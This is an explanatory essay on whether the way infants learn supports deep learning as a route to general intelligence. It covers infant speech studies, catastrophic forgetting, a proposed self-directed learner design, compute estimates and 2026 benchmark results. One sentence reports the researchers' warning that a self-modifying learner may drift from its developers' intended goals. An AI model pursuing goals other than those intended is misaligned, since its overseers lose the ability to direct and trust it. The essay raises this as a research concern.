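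The infants then had to turn their heads when one Mandarin consonant changed to another. Those who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and the control group scored 56.7%, while guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives, and the effect did not fade over the 2 to 12 days between the last session and the test. When Kuhl and colleagues played other infants DVDs of the same speakers and material, with or without the picture, those infants showed no measurable learning.

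Only 10 infants in the Mandarin group and 11 in the control group finished the first experiment, so the exact scores are uncertain. It is also unclear how the live speakers helped. They may have held the infants' attention, or their gaze may have connected the sounds with the toys. Infants can learn from recordings in simpler cases. For example, Saffran's 8-month-olds picked out nonsense words after two minutes. Kuhl and colleagues think that natural speech from several people is a much harder problem, and that being with other people helps infants solve it.

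Self-supervised networks can learn to distinguish speech sounds from recordings alone, although they usually get hundreds of hours of audio. If the result with infants is right, such networks reach a similar ability in a different way. That weakens the analogy between networks and infants, but it also suggests that a machine may not need other people to learn this skill.

### Children against language models

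Alison Gopnik thinks language models are more like libraries or printing than like a child, because they pass on what people already know, whereas children also discover things. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compared language models and children on problems that call for an unusual use of an ordinary object. One problem was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't help; a plant pot, which would work; and a succulent. In a separate task, people chose the object that went best with the usual tool.

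| | Chose the usual companion | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |

Language models matched objects that go together almost as well as people did, but they were much worse at finding a new use for an object. They tended to choose the coffee lid in both tasks.

Gopnik's group also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. A learner who discovers that it takes two will interpret every later trial differently. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks on a virtual version of the machine. The researchers described the children's trials in words to language models, which struggled to draw the right conclusions.

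These results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, because the models tested date from 2023 or earlier and included GPT-3.5. A newer model might choose the plant pot because it reasoned about heat or because its training data described the experiment, so a fair retest would need new problems.

The blicket experiments also complicate the case for learning by acting. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trying things, struggled with the detector too. The children evidently had something more than the freedom to act, such as a good sense of which rules were worth testing.

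### Why networks overwrite what they knew

In continual learning, a system keeps learning from new experience for as long as it is in use, without losing what it learned earlier. Children learn this way all the time, but it is hard for neural networks because the same weights hold many different pieces of knowledge.

Suppose a unit with no bias predicts whether an object will bounce. It has two inputs, "round" and "rubber", each 1 or 0. After training on rubber balls, both weights are 0.5, so its output for a rubber ball is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. It is then trained only on oranges, which are round but not rubber and should give 0. Gradient descent lowers the weight for "round" to 0 but leaves the weight for "rubber" at 0.5, because that input is 0 for every orange. The output for a rubber ball is now 0.5, although it should still be 1.

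Weights of 0 and 1 would give the right answer for both objects, and training on a mixture of balls and oranges would produce them. Training on oranges alone would not raise the unit's weight for "rubber". In a large network the same thing can happen to thousands of skills at once, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, training minimises

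error on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ is its importance for the old task and λ sets the strength of the protection. Both weights matter equally for rubber balls, so each F can be set to 1. If λ is 2, the weight for "round" settles at 0.25 and the other stays at 0.5. The unit outputs 0.75 for a ball and 0.25 for an orange, so the protection preserves more of what it learned about balls but reduces what it learns about oranges.

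Another remedy is to replay old examples along with new ones. That would solve the problem with the oranges, but it requires a store of past experience. In the BabyCL experiment on word learning, replay from a large store recovered only about half of what the network lost by seeing a child's life once and in order. Brains seem to use replay too. When a rat rests or sleeps, cells that fired in sequence along its route fire again in the same order, usually much faster.

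Developers of language models mostly avoid forgetting by keeping the weights fixed during use. The leading systems of 2026 can still learn within a conversation, and software can save written notes for later sessions. This is enough for many facts and instructions, but it works less well for skills that are hard to put into words, which people gain through practice. Sutton argues that systems need to learn more than this during use because the world is too big to teach in advance. New employees become useful by learning about their particular clients and colleagues, which no training set could cover.

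Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use. This is fair if learning means a lasting change to the model. They acknowledge growing research on language models, speech recognisers and robots that adapt while running, but regard these adaptations as minor variations on a rigid system compared with children, who can learn a whole language "at test time".

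Patel thinks a fairly simple addition might be enough. Researchers have told him that simply training a model on everything it observes does not work well. He suggests letting a model decide when to retrain itself and on what, and rewarding it if this helps it solve problems too long to fit into one context. He is unsure how well this would work.

### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues think continual learning needs a more thorough redesign. Engineers now choose the data, decide when each kind of training starts and stops, and check the results. The proposed design would automate these tasks.

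System A learns by observing, as self-supervised networks do. It can find useful patterns in huge amounts of data, but it can't choose which data to collect. System B learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning, and can discover solutions that nobody has shown it, but it needs a great many attempts. A realistic simulated body can move in some 200 to 300 separate ways, such as by bending a joint. With only two options for each of 200 movements, there would be about 10⁶⁰ combinations at any moment.

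Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the scene, predictions of what an action would do, and a reward for finding something surprising. System B can turn the head, pick up an object or walk into the next room, which gives System A better data.

System M controls which of the other systems learns, from what and when. It monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction errors, pain, tiredness, or a face looking straight at the learner, but does not process sights or movements itself. Based on these signals, it opens or closes connections between the other systems and a memory of past events. A toddler alone with a strange toy might explore it at random. If a parent makes eye contact and demonstrates the toy, System M would direct the toddler's attention to the parent and store what happened. During sleep, it would disconnect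 the senses and muscles and replay the day's events. Its use of eye contact as a signal could also explain Kuhl's result, since a recording cannot respond to an infant's gaze.

In this proposal, System M, the controller, stays the same throughout life, and only Systems A and B learn. That seems to conflict with the way people pick up new study methods at school. Dupoux and colleagues reply that a system with a fixed controller can still learn from conversation and imagination, and that people can acquire study methods this way.

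The three systems depend on one another, so it is hard to see how any of them could get started. Dupoux and colleagues would leave this to an outer loop modelled on evolution. A set of numbers φ, which plays the part of a genome, determines System M and the starting states of the other two. During each simulated life, the learner repeatedly updates itself:

(A, B) → Update(M, A, B, environment)

At the end of that life, a fitness function scores how well the learner did, and the outer loop adjusts φ to improve the scores of later learners. People design only the fitness function and the environments, which would start out simple and become more varied and less predictable.

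A whole life provides only one data point for the outer loop, and Dupoux and colleagues expect the loop to need millions of lives. If each lasted five years, a million lives would add up to five million years of simulated experience. The simulator would have to run much faster than real time and still be realistic enough for the learner to see, touch and meet others in it.

### The closest existing systems

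Nobody had built the whole design when Dupoux and colleagues published it. The closest systems combine observation and action but leave the decisions about learning to engineers. The game-playing programs MuZero and Dreamer learn a model of the game and plan with it, and they have outplayed people. In 2024 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues trained a network to predict sequences of a humanoid robot's sensations and movements. This made later reinforcement learning easier, and the robot could then walk over difficult real-world terrain.

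In 2025 Meta researchers also used V-JEPA 2 to control robot arms. They took the version trained on over a million hours of video and trained an added part on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects by comparing the predicted results of different movements with a picture of the goal. This is good evidence that passive watching can greatly reduce the practice a machine needs. But the training had two fixed stages, and the arm did not keep learning from its own mistakes.

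Dupoux and colleagues estimate that fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, but they give no calculation to support this. The estimate applies to machines that manage their own learning, so it is little help in predicting when AI might reach general intelligence by another route. The researchers also warn that the more freedom a system has to explore and change itself, the harder it becomes to guarantee that it still pursues the goals its developers intended.

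## Does resemblance to infant learning support a route to general intelligence?

The first three premises of the argument are that groups of artificial units can do what neurons do, that training a network resembles an infant's learning at a high level, and that infants reach general intelligence by learning. Even if all three are true, the conclusion still needs the fourth premise, that systems alike in these respects can reach similar results.

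### When an analogy is a good argument

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a general test for arguments from analogy. Such an argument is strong if the features that two things share help to cause the result, and if no known difference between them removes something the result depends on. The number of shared features matters much less. For example, two cars of the same colour may have very different top speeds, but this is unlikely if they have the same engine, weight and shape.

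Birds and aircraft are a useful case because people understand the causes. A wing can hold up a weight if its lift is at least as great:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the airspeed, S is the wing area, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 weighed about 340 kg with its pilot, so it needed roughly 3,300 newtons of lift. With 47 square metres of wing and an airspeed of about 14 metres a second, C had to be about 0.6. A 9 kg albatross with 0.6 square metres of wing and the same C would have to glide at about 20 metres a second, which is roughly the speed at which albatrosses glide.

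The equation has no term for feathers or flapping. Inventors who built flapping machines copied the most obvious feature of bird flight and had almost no success. In 1799 George Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion, and successful aeroplanes have followed that plan. The Wrights took one important idea from birds, twisting the wing tips to keep their balance. So birds were a good source of ideas, but inventors needed measurements of lift to find out which ones to keep.

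Nobody has an equation like this for general intelligence, so it is hard to tell whether the resemblances between networks and infants matter, as wing area does for flight, or are incidental, like feathers.

One check is to look for a learner with the same features but a different result. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned some things sooner than Donald, such as responding to simple commands, but she never learned to speak. She had real neurons, an infant's way of learning and much the same home as a human child. If those features were enough for human intelligence, Gua should have acquired far more of it.

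A defender can reasonably answer that a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the argument then depends on scale, which its premises do not mention. The difference between the two species could also come from something human infants inherit, such as a better way of learning.

The premises might leave out other causes too. Sutskever told Patel about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolution built emotions into people's sense of how well they are doing, and that people may need this to act effectively. He thinks pretraining might give a network something equivalent. If he is right about emotions, a network could match an infant in every respect the premises mention and still make poor decisions.

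### What the brain proves and what networks can represent

The brain proves that some physical system can be generally intelligent, and mathematicians have proved that neural networks can represent almost any function. Neither fact implies that training will produce a generally intelligent network, though both often make that conclusion seem more certain than it is.

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. If we grant the first premise, it also implies that some network of artificial units could do what an adult's brain does. But even when we know that something is possible, most of the work of building it can remain. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, yet engineers have spent more than seventy years trying to build a fusion power station.

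The universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function over a limited range of inputs and any error tolerance greater than zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function across the whole range. George Cybenko published one version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik and colleagues published another the same year.

A small example is the function x² for inputs between 0 and 1. With f as the nonlinear function that turns negative sums into zero, two hidden units give

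ŷ = 0.5 f(x) + f(x − 0.5)

This is exact at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the error in between is at most 0.0625. Ten units, with a bend in the line every 0.1, reduce the largest error to 0.0025.

The universal approximation theorem sets no limit on the number of units a network may need. Dividing each of 100 inputs into ten ranges gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real tasks have regularities that make most of those combinations unnecessary, but the theorem does not depend on these regularities or show how to find them. A large enough lookup table can approximate the same functions, so the ability to approximate them is not by itself a reason to expect AGI.

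Even when a small network could do a task, training may fail to find the right weights. In an extended version of the exclusive-or problem, for example, someone secretly chooses some of a network's inputs, and the right output is 1 whenever an odd number of the chosen inputs are on. A network with one hidden layer and about as many units as inputs can compute this rule. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to discover it from examples. With 30 inputs, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible choices. A guess that includes nine of ten chosen inputs and misses the last is right only half the time, no better than a guess that includes none. The slope of the error therefore contains almost no information about which way to change the weights, and the networks with 30 inputs did no better than chance.

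People would presumably do badly at this too, so the example isn't evidence that brains learn better than networks. It shows only that training may fail to find a solution that the network could represent.

Infants also prove that some combination of starting state, learning rule and experience leads to general intelligence. But to apply this to networks, we would need to know that they match infants in the respects that matter, which is the fourth premise. The best evidence that training can produce general intelligence in networks has to come from training them.

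### How much computation a childhood takes

Researchers can use the brain as a guide without relying on any detailed resemblance, by estimating how much computation would match what it does. Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One method starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

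Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, multiplied this figure by a billion seconds, which is about 32 years:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra called this the "lifetime anchor" and gave it a weight of only 5% among her estimates of what it would take to train transformative AI. Another estimate, based on all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, came to about 10⁴¹. The two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the training requirement depends heavily on whether training has to replace only childhood learning or evolution as well.

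Developers passed the lifetime anchor long ago. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text. At about six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. PaLM was not generally intelligent, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough by itself.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan provided newer figures in December 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out larger models. 10²⁶ operations equal 100 human lifetimes at Carlsmith's central estimate, and between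 one and 10,000 lifetimes across his range.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2021 that this whole method is misguided. In his view, brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs doesn't indicate how much the other needs. As an analogy, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with that much power.

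The figures for data support Yudkowsky. A training run of 10²⁶ operations could involve about 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens, whereas a brain has far more connections and takes in far fewer words. Even with the same total computation, the network and the brain might learn very different things.

Training methods also change what each operation achieves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3. But Radar Digital reports that o3 scored higher on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

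Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, defended the use of such estimates in 2022. He accepted that algorithms matter, but argued that evolution pushes brains towards efficient designs and competition does the same for networks, so the total computation used in learning should predict ability fairly well among efficient systems. He estimated lifetime computation at 10¹¹ operations for a roundworm, 10¹⁷ for a honeybee, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a human. AlexNet, at 5 × 10¹⁷, came just above the bee, and GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³, between the raven and the human. On this view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that grew larger and had longer to learn, until language let each person learn from everyone else. Cannell put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%.

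Cannell's estimate of 10²⁵ looks better in 2026 than Cotra's low weight for the lifetime anchor, because models trained with roughly that much computation, or somewhat more, have become extremely capable. However, Cannell chose the 17 examples himself, and there is no common scale for comparing a bee with an image classifier. The required amount of computation also keeps falling as methods improve, so it cannot be a fixed property of intelligence. Even if Cannell is right, his theory does little to support the analogy with infants, because it covers the number of operations but almost nothing else about how an infant learns.

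### What text-trained models could do by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two differ only in sign, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, while the number needed for the determinant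 does not.

The models behind such results learn first by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning. Their data, learning signals and order of training differ greatly from an infant's. Networks trained on what one child sees and hears have learned common nouns and basic facts about motion and depth, but they have not proved theorems. Much of what people call intelligence evidently does not require learning that resembles an infant's.

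Childhood contributes to the models indirectly, because people who were once infants wrote the text, and the models might be far less capable without that contribution. But this only explains where the knowledge came from, and a network can use the products of human learning without learning as humans do. Sutskever told Patel that he doesn't think pretraining has a human counterpart. He said it plays some of the role of both childhood and evolution, but a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows much less and somehow knows it more deeply.

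### Mistakes on easy questions

If people do know things more deeply, models should sometimes fail where people find the answer obvious. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures with 544 questions that most people can answer. One requires counting how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

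The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Given four tries at each question, they could solve every family, so they had the necessary ability but did not use it reliably.

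Small error rates can matter a lot in long tasks. If a model is right 97% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets four steps in a row right 89% of the time, but a hundred only 5% of the time. Real agents can check their work and go back to fix mistakes, which is partly how they finish long proofs and programs, but checking is harder in tasks that have nothing like a proof checker.

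Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This fits the idea that a model trained mostly on text lacks something that children learn from years of looking, but it would also fit if developers had put more effort into text. An infant could not count the mugs either, so the test does not directly compare models with infants.

The questions also overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, although they are good for finding weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd.

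### Learning a game without instructions

An infant's most impressive ability is learning new things, and the ARC-AGI tests try to measure this ability in machines. The first version, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, somewhat as a toddler does with an unfamiliar toy.

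Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2, in a contest for programs that run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. Faisal attributes the progress partly to test-time adaptation, in which a program adjusts itself to each new task during the test.

The results of the leading commercial models depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's own harness it scored 99.9%. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with such a harness.

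Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher figure to OpenAI's software. But much of what the software provides seems to be memory. With the official harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its previous reasoning and compress it as it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with these settings. A person who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would also play badly, so it seems fair to let a model remember. Still, it matters that engineers had to add this memory from outside, whereas an infant has it from the start.

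A model trained on text and then by reinforcement learning can work out an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game by acting in it, without changing its weights. This is a serious problem for the view that a network must learn like an infant before it can explore. However, the games are small worlds with few possible actions, and a player can finish one without learning anything it must remember for months.

Developers may also prepare their models for this kind of test. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that researchers who want good scores take inspiration from the tests when they design reinforcement learning tasks. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel both expected a student who did very well after only 100 hours to have a better career. Scores on new puzzles are better evidence of general learning than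 scores in programming contests, but they don't show how much a model has practised on similar puzzles.

### Finished skills or the ability to learn

How much all this supports the argument about infants depends on what AGI means. If it means a finished set of skills, as in OpenAI's definition of a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, then resemblance to infants hardly matters. Developers can train a model on whatever data and rewards produce those skills, and the evidence from 2026 makes it plausible that deep learning could produce most of the intellectual ones. The remaining doubts are about reliability and the range of jobs. As EconoTimes (2026) points out, Astra's puzzle scores do not show whether it meets OpenAI's definition, because OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable tasks.

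Sutskever thinks this kind of definition sets the wrong goal. He told Patel that the term AGI caught on as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then seemed to produce general ability, because more of it made models better at almost everything. But judged by skills already learned, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because every person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He would rather build a mind that can learn any job, which he compared to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. He expects such a system to do some of its learning by trial and error after release.

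On that definition, infants matter more and the evidence from 2026 is weaker. AGI has to learn a great deal from little experience, and children are the best example of such learning. That gives researchers a good reason to study how children learn, but a weaker reason to copy them, since an engineer might reach the same efficiency in another way, much as aircraft get lift without flapping their wings.

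A machine might also become a general learner without learning as efficiently as a child. Patel suggested in the interview that copies of one model could each learn a different job and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. If a model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies could collect it in a tenth of the time. This would work well for jobs that are much the same everywhere, such as processing insurance claims, but badly where experience is scarce, as at a small company with few clients, because more copies could not gather more experience than those clients provide. There the model would need to learn from a few examples almost as well as a person does.
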